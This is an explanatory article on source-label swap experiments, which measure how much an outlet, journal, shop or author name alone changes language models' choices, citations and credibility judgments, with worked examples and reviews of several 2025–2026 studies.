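# Source-label swap experiments: how much an outlet, domain or author name alone changes what a language model selects and trusts

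## What a source-label swap measures

A source-label swap tests how much the name attached to a text affects a large language model's judgment of it. In the simplest version, the experimenter gives a model two news articles about the same event, one labeled "Associated Press" and the other "Fox News", and asks which is better journalism. The experimenter then swaps the labels without changing the articles and asks again. A model that judged only the articles would pick the same one both times. If the model picks whichever article is labeled "Associated Press" both times, it is choosing by the label.

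The name is a *source label*, a term that also covers web domains, author descriptions and any other attribution shown with the content. A *label swap* keeps the content fixed and changes or exchanges only the source labels. The *label effect* is the change in the model's output that the label alone causes, usually given in percentage points. Some experimenters instead report a *flip rate*, the share of answers or recommendations that change when only the label changes. The flip rate can be high while the net label effect is near zero, for example when a name helps articles on some topics and hurts them on others. A model has a *source preference* if it consistently favours content under some labels over equally good content under others.

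Source preferences matter in practice because language models now choose on people's behalf. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that search and act over several steps, as they picked products, hotels and scholarly papers. An agent's source preference affects what its users receive and which shops and publishers get business.

Where a source preference comes from is a separate question, and discussing it requires some terms for how developers train a model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind that answers people in a chat. This stage usually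 includes *preference training*, in which people or other models mark one response as better than another and the model learns to produce the better kind. One common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Song and colleagues built such pairs for shopping, where the better response picked the product closer to the shopper's request.

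A model could learn to favour an outlet during pretraining, from what people have written about it on the web, or during later training, from pairs in which the winning response happened to favour it. Comparing models that share a base helps to separate the two. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained from the same Llama base model, and a difference between such models must come from the later training.

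### Label swaps on human readers

Psychologists ran this experiment on people long before anyone ran it on language models. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed questions, including whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. They wrote two versions of each article, with much the same facts but opposite conclusions, and paired each version with each of two sources. Some booklets attributed the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed it to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, while 1% had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

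The main analysis covers 61 students and 244 readings. Opinion moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases when the article carried a trusted name, and in a net 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The students learned the facts roughly as well either way, so the label seems to have affected what they accepted rather than what they learned. Four weeks later, the gap in opinion had almost disappeared.

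Hovland and Weiss noted that their design had no neutral baseline, so they could not tell whether the trusted names had increased persuasion or the distrusted names had reduced it. Any experiment on language models that only swaps two labels has the same limitation.

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) included a baseline without source names. About 3,400 Americans rated the trustworthiness of current articles from seven outlets on a five-point scale, and the website showed the outlet's name to a random half of them. Showing the name lowered the mean rating from 3.22 to 3.08 for articles without a picture, and from 3.23 to 3.07 for articles with one. These small drops average over much larger shifts in opposite directions. For Fox News stories without a picture, showing the name lowered Democrats' mean rating from 3.26 to 2.10 and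 raised Republicans' from 3.31 to 3.95. However, the website never swapped one outlet's name for another, and people chose which articles to rate, so a visible name may have changed which stories they opened as well as what they thought of them.

### Four arrangements

An experimenter who works with models has to deal with *position bias*, a sometimes severe tendency to pick an item because of its place in the list. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of *Guardian* science articles, all held to a similar length, and showed each pair in both orders. When the models had to name a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts reversed with the order, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. The favoured place also depended on the layout, so no fixed correction for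 "first place" would have worked. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the original article was above the summaries, but leaned towards the second when the article was below them.

Order also affects judgments outside summaries. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that grade other models' responses, the judging models kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the order of the responses changed.

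The usual remedy is to test every combination of label and place. In an invented example, a model chooses between two articles, and the experimenter tracks one of them. The tracked article appears under label A or label B, in first or second place, and the other article takes the remaining label and place. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chooses the tracked article.

| Label on the article | In first place | In second place | Average |
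|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The label effect is the difference between the two averages, 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. Each label is in first place in half of its trials, so any advantage from first place raises both averages equally and cancels out in the subtraction. The model still has a position bias, which the columns show is also 20 points, with the article winning 70% of the time in first place and 50% in second.

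Two arrangements would not have been enough to measure the label's effect. Comparing A in first place with B in second gives 80 − 40 = 40 points, twice the true effect, while comparing A in second place with B in first gives 60 − 60 = 0, which makes the label appear to have no effect.

Song and colleagues used these four arrangements for pairs of search results that met the same requirements. They took how often the model chose an item under the label it tended to favour and subtracted how often it chose an item under the label it tended to avoid. Applied to both articles in the invented example, this method would give 60% minus 40%, or the same 20 points.

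Balancing the order also gives the right result for a model with no preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values implicit in models' choices, suggests that an indifferent model might always answer "A" when it has to choose between "A" and "B". Such a model would choose the article in 100% of trials when it came first and 0% when it came second, under either label. The average would be 50% for both labels, so the measured label effect would correctly be zero. But a strong habit of this kind leaves little room for a label to change the model's choice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found weaker source preferences where position bias was stronger, and concluded that their estimates were, if anything, too low.

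Studies can calculate these percentages in different ways. Song and colleagues set their models to answer the same prompt the same way each time, so they calculated percentages by counting choices over many different pairs. Schuster and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer, first with no source named and then with sources attached, and took the difference. They also compared named sources with a statement that no source was available, which provides the kind of baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked.

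### When a label is good evidence

A label effect of 20 points may look like a fault, but readers have good reason to care who wrote something. Suppose that two sources contradict each other on a point of fact and that exactly one of them is right. The first source is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, and their errors are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The contradiction rules out the remaining cases, in which both are right or both wrong, so the first source is right with probability

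0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%.

When two sources contradict each other and a reader has nothing else to go on, the reader should side with the more reliable source, and should switch sides if the names are swapped. In a test built from such contradictions, a flip rate of 100% would be a sign of good judgement. A swap can therefore show that a label affects a model's choice, but can't show by itself that the model gives the label too much weight.

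The calculation applies Bayes' rule, which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, take as the ideal for judging whether a change of answer is warranted. They concede that in ordinary use nobody knows the two quantities the rule needs, the model's initial confidence and the informativeness of the source. To check whether models at least respond to a source's reliability in the right direction, they added a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, credited it to a source with a stated record of past accuracy, and raised the record step by step. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the answer more often as the record improved. A label should have this effect, but the result does not show whether the size of the response was right.

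*Authority bias* means giving a prestigious or official label more weight than its reliability justifies for the task. To establish it, an experimenter needs a standard that the swap does not supply, and researchers use three tests for this.

One measure is whether a model selects an item that meets fewer of the user's requirements over one that meets more. Song and colleagues call this an *inversion*, and they counted inversions in real search results. The test is only as good as the list of requirements. If a listing leaves out the price, a model may be using the shop's name to guess it, and may guess sensibly. Still, if a label often leads a model to pick the worse item, users miss out on something they asked for.

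A swap can also measure whether a model abandons a correct answer it has already given. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) report that a note crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. But Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by how it turned out. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model is 80% sure of the right one, and a source that is right 95% of the time names the other. The odds that the source is right are 0.2 × 0.95 to 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.19 to 0.04, which is a probability of 83%. The model should switch, even though the source is wrong this time. The test is strongest when the model had good grounds for its first answer and the label comes with no track record.

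The third is whether the label still influences the model after the user has asked the model to ignore it. In the first large test on news outlets, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any particular source. Judging the result doesn't require knowing how reliable the outlets are, because the user has already decided that the label should get no weight. A failure might, however, reflect a general weakness at following instructions. The test also doesn't show whether models should ignore labels when no user has asked them to, which may be why Khan and colleagues decline to say whether source preferences are undesirable in themselves.

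### Forced choice between identical texts

The cleanest way to isolate a label's effect is to put different labels on two texts that say the same thing. This design is also the most likely to exaggerate the effect, because the content gives the model no reason to prefer either text. If the model must choose one, a very slight preference for a label can decide every trial.

In another invented example, label A raises the probability that a model chooses an article from 50% to 51%, and label B lowers it to 49%. An experimenter who compares the probabilities finds a label effect of 2 percentage points. Another experimenter has the model always give its most likely answer, finds that it chooses the article every time under A and never under B, and reports an effect of 100 points. Both measurements are correct, but neither shows how much the label would matter if the competing article were noticeably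 better.

Position bias affects a model's choice more when neither option is clearly better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between risky options and showed each pair in both layouts. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was clearly better, 14% of those that involved a trade-off between risk and return, and 42% of those in which the two options were worth the same to the model. There is no obvious reason why a weak source preference would behave differently. It could decide nearly every choice between articles that are identical except for the source label, and almost none between articles of unequal quality.

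Letting the model decline to choose sometimes changes its measured preferences a great deal. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on moral values rather than sources. It compared each model's *stated preference*, its answer when asked which of two values matters more, with its *revealed preference*, the value it favors when choosing in concrete dilemmas. (For sources, the stated preference is the model's answer when asked which source is better.) When the models could also reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. Much of the apparent ranking had come from forcing a choice. The options offered also affected how closely stated and revealed preferences agreed. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the stated-preference questions allowed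 a neutral reply.

But when Zarei and colleagues let their judges call two summaries equal, verdicts became less stable under a change of order in six of eight settings, partly because a judge would now call a pair equal in one order and pick a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the option, yet with the article placed first, the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order rose from 53% to 70%. Stability improved in every setting only when the judges also wrote an analysis of each summary, criterion by criterion, before comparing them.

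Schuster and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on source labels. They had models settle contradictions between two equally plausible tables about fictional people, places and things. In one version of the test, the models could reply that the question had no answer. With no source named, Qwen2.5-32B gave that reply an average probability of 59%, while the smallest OLMo-2 model gave it 0.2%. Most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the tables indicated which was right. Even with this option, 11 of the 13 models ranked the types of source in the same order as when they had to choose between the tables.

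So a source preference can keep its direction when the model is allowed to abstain, at least in this setting. Its strength is harder to measure, because an experimenter has to make one of the texts worse and check whether the model still chooses it when it has the preferred label. The inversion rate is one such measure, for pairs of items that differ by a single requirement.

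## Identical news stories under different outlet names

Khan and colleagues presented their study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested twelve models from six developers (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) on the names of news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Their main list of outlets has 60 names, of which the news aggregator AllSides classifies 20 as left, 20 as centre and 20 as right.

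Each model was tested in two ways. In the direct test, which measures stated preferences, the model ranks two outlets by journalistic standards from their names alone. The prompt tells it to act as a journalist with decades of experience and use its existing knowledge. In the indirect test, which measures revealed preferences, the model acts as a news editor. It reads two short articles about the same event, each with an outlet's name attached, and picks the one it would rather publish "based on journalistic standards".

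The experimenters gave ChatGPT a one-line topic, such as rain cutting short a Macklemore concert in Chicago, and had it write a headline and a paragraph repeatedly until they had two versions that differed in headline and content. They collected five such pairs in each of five subject areas. Khan and colleagues' conference poster calls the paired articles "semantically identical", which probably overstates their similarity a little, since ChatGPT had to fill in most of the details and nothing made it fill them in the same way each time. These differences matter less because the experimenters tried every combination to cancel the effects of position and order, so a better-written version helped every outlet equally often. The models also had to give their choice before their explanation, so they could not use the explanation to work out an answer.

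### From choices to rankings

Each outlet met every other outlet the same number of times, which makes ranking them simple. An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won:

P(outlet) = comparisons the outlet won / all comparisons that included it.

An outlet whose name made no difference would score 50%. Sorting the outlets by score gives the model's ranking. Methods such as the Elo ratings used in chess correct for some players facing stronger opponents than others, but this design has no such imbalance.

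To compare two rankings, Khan and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of outlets and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Suppose one model ranks four outlets as Reuters, BBC, Fox News, *Daily Mail*, and another ranks them as BBC, Reuters, Fox News, *Daily Mail*. The four outlets make six pairs. The models agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

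The models' rankings broadly agreed, and most put outlets from the left and centre above those from the right. But tau does not measure the strength of a preference. Two models can have a tau of 1 even if one chooses its favourite outlet 85% of the time and the other only 55%. Some models treated the sources in a test so evenly that no ranking was possible.

### How strong the preferences were

The study measures strength of preference by the standard deviation of the preference percentages, which is how far the outlets are spread around 50%. The table shows it for the 60 outlets. A number followed by B in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

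| Model | Spread when ranking outlets (direct) | Spread when choosing articles (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
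| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 |

The standard deviation of the outlets' win rates can be at most about 29.5 points. It would reach that level if a model always followed one strict ranking of all 60 outlets, so that the top outlet won 100% of its comparisons, the bottom outlet won 0%, and the others were evenly spaced between them. Nine of the twelve models come close to this in the direct test, so they have a nearly fixed ranking of outlets when asked about them by name.

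The spread was smaller in eleven of the twelve models when they chose between articles, but in several it was still large. If the outlets' percentages were evenly spaced, a spread of 21 points would mean they ranged from about 14% to 86%, and a spread of 4 points would mean about 43% to 57%. The outlet name therefore determined many of Qwen2.5-7B's choices but few of those made by DeepSeek-Llama, which shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B.

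Some narrowing between the two columns is expected, because the articles differ a little and give the model something besides the outlet names to choose by. Not all of the gap, then, should be read as a failure of the models to act on what they say. Mistral-Nemo, for instance, had a nearly strict order of outlets when asked directly, but only half the spread of Llama-3.1-8B when it chose articles.

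The online shops are a better test of the gap because the two listings had the same product, price and description, and differed only in the shop's name. Ministral-8B ranked 70 shops in a nearly strict order when asked directly, with a spread of 28.8 points, but the spread was 0.4 when it chose between listings. The content of the listings cannot have outweighed the name, since they were otherwise identical. Position bias is a likelier explanation, because a model that always picks the first listing has a spread of zero. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B had a spread of 0.00 on this test. A low figure in the right-hand column may therefore mean either that the model had no source preference or that its habit of picking by position hid one.

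Khan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models have stronger source preferences. The study tested a larger and a smaller model from each of five developers. When choosing articles, the larger Llama, Qwen and Phi models had a wider spread across the 60 outlets than the smaller ones, though the difference was small for Phi. But GPT-4.1-Nano had a wider spread than the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, and Ministral-8B had a wider spread than the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The clearest difference is between the smallest models, with one or two billion parameters, and models several times their size.

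The researchers also tested a second list of 60 outlets from the United States, Europe and China. When choosing articles, all twelve models showed a smaller spread on this list than on the first. Perhaps the models had only weak associations with many of the foreign names, such as *Guang Ming Daily* or *El Periódico*. American outlets may also differ more in reputation, since the first list includes both Reuters and Breitbart.

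### The same name in another field, and the same source under another name

In tests with academic journals, the model's preference for a famous name depended on the subject of the papers. Khan and colleagues took the titles and abstracts of recent papers, had ChatGPT reword each one twice, and attached the names of different journals and conferences to the two versions. The model then chose papers for a university seminar. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. Subtracting the rival names' shares of 4% and 81% gives a label effect of +92 percentage points for health and −62 for computer vision.

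A sensible academic would use the journal's name in roughly this way, because its reviewers know medicine and their approval is worth less for a paper on image recognition. The 92 points may overstate the name's influence, since the two abstracts describe the same research and a forced choice between equals tends to exaggerate any preference.

Some outlets' results also depended, less sensibly, on how the experimenters wrote the source's name. They identified outlets by name, by web address, and by their handles and account addresses on X and Instagram. The rankings mostly held up, but Associated Press Fact Check won 80% of its comparisons under its full name and only 53%, barely better than chance, as @apfactcheck. Both names refer to the same organisation, so its reliability doesn't explain the difference. A reader might trust a handle a little less, since anyone can register a plausible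 one, but that would apply to the other outlets' handles too. It seems more likely that the model recognised "Associated Press" but failed to connect the abbreviation with it. If so, an impostor might benefit from a name that merely looks right, and Khan and colleagues warn organisations to guard against impersonation.

The models handled credentials even less consistently. In these tests, the experimenters replaced the source's name with a fact about it, such as its number of followers or the year it was founded. "Established in year Y" and "K years old" convey the same information, yet models often treated them as signs of different levels of prestige. An outlet's age should carry the same weight in either wording, so rewording can expose an error in how a model uses labels even without an agreed standard of how reliable the sources are.

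Stated and revealed preferences differed on follower counts. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers on X, but it gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between articles. The h5-index, a citation score for journals and conferences, was the exception to the generally inconsistent results. It is the largest number h such that h of the articles a journal published in the last five complete years have at least h citations each. Every model preferred higher scores, both when comparing the scores alone and when choosing papers. Unlike follower counts, the h5-index is meant for ranking publications, and much of what people write about it treats it that way.

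### Real articles with exchanged labels

Short paragraphs by ChatGPT are a poor substitute for journalism, and the experimenters deliberately made the paired versions alike. Khan and colleagues therefore used the AllSides website, which shows left, centre and right outlets' reports on the same event side by side. They collected 5,000 items from its headline pages and kept the 3,855 events with complete data. For each event, the model read three articles and picked the one it would publish.

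The experimenters tested this choice under six conditions, shuffling the articles so that each political leaning appeared in each position equally often. In the first condition, the model saw titles and texts without the outlets' names. The second added the names. The third added an instruction not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to judge only the article's quality. In the last three, they swapped the labels of two of the three articles: left with right, left with centre, and centre with right.

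Experiments need to swap the labels because outlet and content are correlated in ordinary news. Left-leaning outlets, for example, publish most left-leaning articles. If a model picks left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, it may be responding to the outlets, the politics or the writing, and observing more of its choices won't show which. An invented example shows how swapping the labels helps. Its figures give the share of events for which a model chooses each article.

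| Condition | Left-leaning article | Centre article | Right-leaning article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Names shown | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Left and right names exchanged | 18% | 48% | 34% |

With the outlet names hidden, this model favours the left-leaning article over the right-leaning one by 15 points. Showing the true names widens the gap to 38 points. When the names are swapped, so that the right-leaning article appears under a left-leaning outlet's name, the model favours the right-leaning article by 16 points.

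The last two rows give separate estimates for the effects of label and content. The model chose articles carrying the left outlet's name 48% of the time in one condition and 34% in the other, for an average of 41%. Articles carrying the right outlet's name were chosen 10% and 18% of the time, for an average of 14%, so the label made a difference of 27 points. Averaged across both labels, the left-leaning article was chosen 33% of the time and the right-leaning article 22%, so the content made a difference of 11 points. If only content affected the choice, each article would have been chosen at the same rate in all three rows. If only labels did, the two articles would have been chosen equally often with the names hidden, and their rates would have switched exactly when the names were swapped.

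In the study, showing the outlet names substantially changed which stories the models chose, and swapping the names changed the balance again. Models selected right-leaning stories when those stories carried the name of a left or centre outlet. The shift favoured the same outlets that had ranked higher in the earlier tests. Most models followed this pattern, but the smaller Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral models chose about equally from the left, centre and right groups.

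So the labels contribute to the models' leaning towards left and centre news, but it is less clear whether they account for all of it. Khan and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. In the abstract on the conference website, they write that the leaning "arises from higher trust in certain sources rather than the content itself", but in the body of the paper they write that source preferences further enhance the skew against right-leaning stories, which implies that some of the skew was already there. The second, weaker claim is safer, because swapping labels can show that the label matters but can't rule out an effect of the content. To rule that out, the models would also have to choose evenly when the names are hidden.

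A model may also be able to identify a real news article's outlet after the source label is removed. The text may mention the outlet, quote its reporters or follow a recognisable house style, and a model trained on many thousands of articles from *The New York Times* may recognise another one without the label. Some of the apparent preference for content in the first condition could therefore be a preference for the source.

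Readers often give more credit to a claim that goes against the speaker's interest, as when a party's own newspaper reports a scandal in the party. Swapping outlet names can create the same impression by putting a right-leaning story under a left-leaning outlet's name. A model might then choose the story because the combination is surprising, not because it trusts the outlet more in general. This is less of a problem in comparisons with centre outlets, which have no obvious side to go against.

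### Does the question invite the answer?

In both the ChatGPT articles and the AllSides study, the model has to judge which article best meets "journalistic standards", which include checking facts with several sources, correcting errors and keeping advertisers away from the newsroom. A reader can see little of this in a single article, and almost none of it in one paragraph about a rained-off concert. The outlet's record is much better evidence, so the model has good reason to consider the outlet's name, which the prompt gives on its own line between the title and the text.

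The AllSides study partly answers this objection. Its articles are real and differ in quality, so the model could judge them by more than the names, yet the names still changed its choices. More importantly, the third condition told the models not to use the names. Khan and colleagues report that this instruction did little to reduce the leaning and sometimes increased it. If the models had used the names only because they thought the question called for it, the instruction should have clearly reduced the leaning.

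But the experimenters kept the phrase "journalistic standards" in all six conditions, including the one with the instruction, so the models received somewhat conflicting guidance. They also gave the instruction only with the true labels, so a model that followed it perfectly would still favour the left and centre articles if it preferred their content. The proper comparison is with the hidden-name condition, because a model that ignores the names should choose as if it had never seen them. Swapping the labels under the same instruction would have been an even more decisive test, but the study did not do this.

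A second experiment, with sellers on Amazon, shows that the models could follow instructions about what to weigh. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to put price first. When the prompt put delivery speed first, its choice of the fastest seller rose from 53.9% to 69.3%. However, a model only has to compare numbers to put price first, whereas judging an article's quality regardless of its source requires it to disregard information that may already have affected how it read the text. People find this hard too, which is why many academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers instead of asking them to ignore the names.

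A separate study by Song and colleagues provides the best answer to the objection. They asked only which search result best satisfied the user's request, without mentioning standards, and still found label effects in twelve newer models.

The models in the AllSides study are small and, by late 2026, old. Phi-4, the largest whose size is public, has 14.7 billion parameters, and the two OpenAI models are the lighter versions of a family from April 2025. If source preferences grow with size, the study may understate them in newer, larger models. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found such growth in seven models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the masthead, and measured how strongly each model judged the source credible. In the InternVL family, the gap between the most and least trusted of eight outlets was about six times as wide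 at 14 billion parameters as at 2 billion. Their largest models were still far from the frontier, and the trend may not carry over to every kind of label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a human or an AI had written a comment, and the models' ratings of its logic hardly changed.

### Left-leaning or reliable?

Even a large and persistent preference for some outlets may be justified. The AllSides categories describe politics, but the outlets in them also differ in other ways. The left group includes the Associated Press as well as *Salon*, and the right group includes the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal* as well as Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*. A model that favoured outlets only for their record of accuracy might well choose more often from the left and centre of this list. Swapping labels changes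 an outlet's politics and reputation together, so it cannot separate their effects. The experimenters also did not grade the articles, so the results don't show how often a name led a model to pick a worse one.

Comparisons with professional ratings suggest that the models' opinions of outlets are mostly sound. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) tests three models, most of them much larger than those in the AllSides study, on 47 American and German outlets. The models' ratings agreed consistently well with those of experts and less well with public opinion. For the American outlets, they were closest to the views of people on the centre-left. That resemblance alone is not evidence of political bias if people on the centre-left happen to agree with the experts about American news. However, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models with NewsGuard, a company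 that rates news sites, and finds that they over- or underestimate an outlet's reliability depending on its political orientation, which would not happen if they were tracking reliability alone.

Liao and Cao also asked a version of Qwen2.5 whether each screenshot showed "a credible, trustworthy news source". This question is about the outlet, so the masthead should affect the answer, and it did. With the same articles under both names, the odds of "yes" over "no" were about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times* and about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news sources, although with so few outlets the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model's clearest error was on the *Daily Mail*, where it favoured "yes" by about 4 to 1 and ranked the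 paper above the *Daily Mirror*. Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Mail* a low rating, below the *Mirror*.

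## Outlet names in citations, bias ratings and summaries

People ask models questions about the news more often than they ask which of two articles is better journalism. The model writes an answer that cites some of the pages it has read. An outlet's name could influence which pages the model cites, how it judges an article's politics, and how it words a summary.

### Which article an answer cites

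Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied citations with a dataset called AllSides-2024. It covers 1,340 news events from 2024 and 169 outlets, with one article per event from the left of the AllSides scale and one from the right. They chose 2024 because most models' training data ended earlier, so the models had probably not seen the articles. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a question that both articles could answer. Human annotators checked 50 of the questions and found the two articles equally relevant to 94% of them.

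The model under test reads the question and both articles, each followed by its outlet's name, and writes a short answer citing only one of them. The experimenters run every question in both orders to cancel position bias. They then calculate a citation preference index:

CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100.

An index of 10 means that 55% of the citations went to left-leaning articles and 45% to right-leaning ones. Dai and colleagues repeated the test with the outlet names removed and with the two names exchanged, to separate the outlet's effect from the content's. Khan and colleagues similarly exchanged labels on AllSides stories.

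In one example, both articles reported that the American economy had added 216,000 jobs in December. GPT-4o cited the CNN Business article when the outlet names were correct and the Fox Business article when there were no names. When the names were swapped, it cited the Fox article, which now carried CNN's name.

The first three columns of figures in the table are Dai and colleagues' results for neutral questions. The last two separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content, using the same method as the earlier invented example with AllSides articles. The label effect is half the difference between the index with the true names and the index with the names swapped, and the content effect is half the sum of the two indices.

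| Model | True names | No names | Names exchanged | Label effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. If they are, the content effect should match the index without names, and it does to within a point for every model.

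The title's claim that the source matters more than the content is clearly true for three of the five models. For GPT-4o-mini the two effects are nearly equal, and for GPT-4o the content matters more. GPT-4o still cited left-leaning articles slightly more often when they carried right-leaning outlets' names. Dai and colleagues also suggest that larger models lean further left because they recognise outlets better. That could be true of the two Qwen models, but outlet names affect GPT-4o less than GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o's stronger leaning comes from the content.

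These label effects are small, between 3 and 7 percentage points. One reason may be that the index pools outlets by politics. If a model chose the Associated Press over Breitbart but *The Wall Street Journal* over *Salon*, the two effects would partly cancel out. Some models also cited both articles despite the instruction, which pulls the index towards zero. Even so, exchanging the names moved the index by 6 to 14 points for the language models, compared with less than 2 points for each of six conventional retrieval methods, which rank articles by how well they match the question.

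The wording of the question had a larger effect than the names. GPT-4o's index rose to 24 when it answered questions it had written from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −7 when it had written them from the right-leaning article. Dai and colleagues' figures do not fully support their statement that the outlet's name had the same influence with these slanted questions. With right-slanted questions, swapping the names moved Llama's index from −17.9 to −10.5 and GPT-4o-mini's from −13.1 to −10.0, so both models were more likely to cite an article if it carried a right-leaning outlet's name. Perhaps the models treated a right-leaning outlet as a more relevant source for a right-leaning question. A label effect measured with neutral questions may not apply to the questions that partisans ask.

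Telling the models to keep their citations "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes" made nearly all of them lean further left. The instruction doesn't mention outlets, so a model could follow it and still use their names. Removing the names would prevent that, but Dai and colleagues advise against it because names also help models avoid unreliable sources.

### Why citation counts cannot show a label effect

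A simpler way to study AI search tools is to ask them many questions and count the outlets they cite. Such counts show what users receive, but they can't show how much the outlet's name contributed. For an outlet to appear in an answer, the tool must first retrieve one of its pages and the model must then choose to cite it:

share of answers citing an outlet = share in which the tool retrieves it × share of those in which the model cites it.

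In a hypothetical example, a tool retrieves outlet A for 60% of questions and the model cites it in half of those cases, while the tool retrieves outlet B for only 20% of questions and the model cites it in 90% of those cases. A then appears in 30% of answers and B in 18%, although the model cites B much more often when it is retrieved. Even the citation rate after retrieval does not isolate the effect of the outlet's name, because B's articles may be better.

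For its audit *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news questions to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC as a source for 52.5% of the questions that produced an overview. Perplexity used it for 36%, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never used it.

Blocking is a more likely explanation for the two zeros than a bias against the BBC's name. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages, and OpenAI told City AM that it respects such choices (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Tobitt (2026) explains in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that publishers could at that time withdraw from Gemini without losing their place in Google's search results, but could not withdraw from AI Overviews on the same terms. This may be why the two Google products differed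 so much in how often they cited the BBC. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block, and has said that it works with outside firms that collect pages.

Licensing also makes the counts harder to interpret. *The Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI and appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, more than any other outlet. The deal may have helped, but it doesn't fully explain the outlet's prominence, because *The Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%. The audit can't separate the effects of licensing, article quality and the outlet's name on either figure.

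The way a tool searches can also affect which outlets it cites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI search tools with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% appeared only in the AI tools' results. They suggest this is because AI tools break a question into several smaller searches, which would bring up different pages before the model could prefer one outlet to another.

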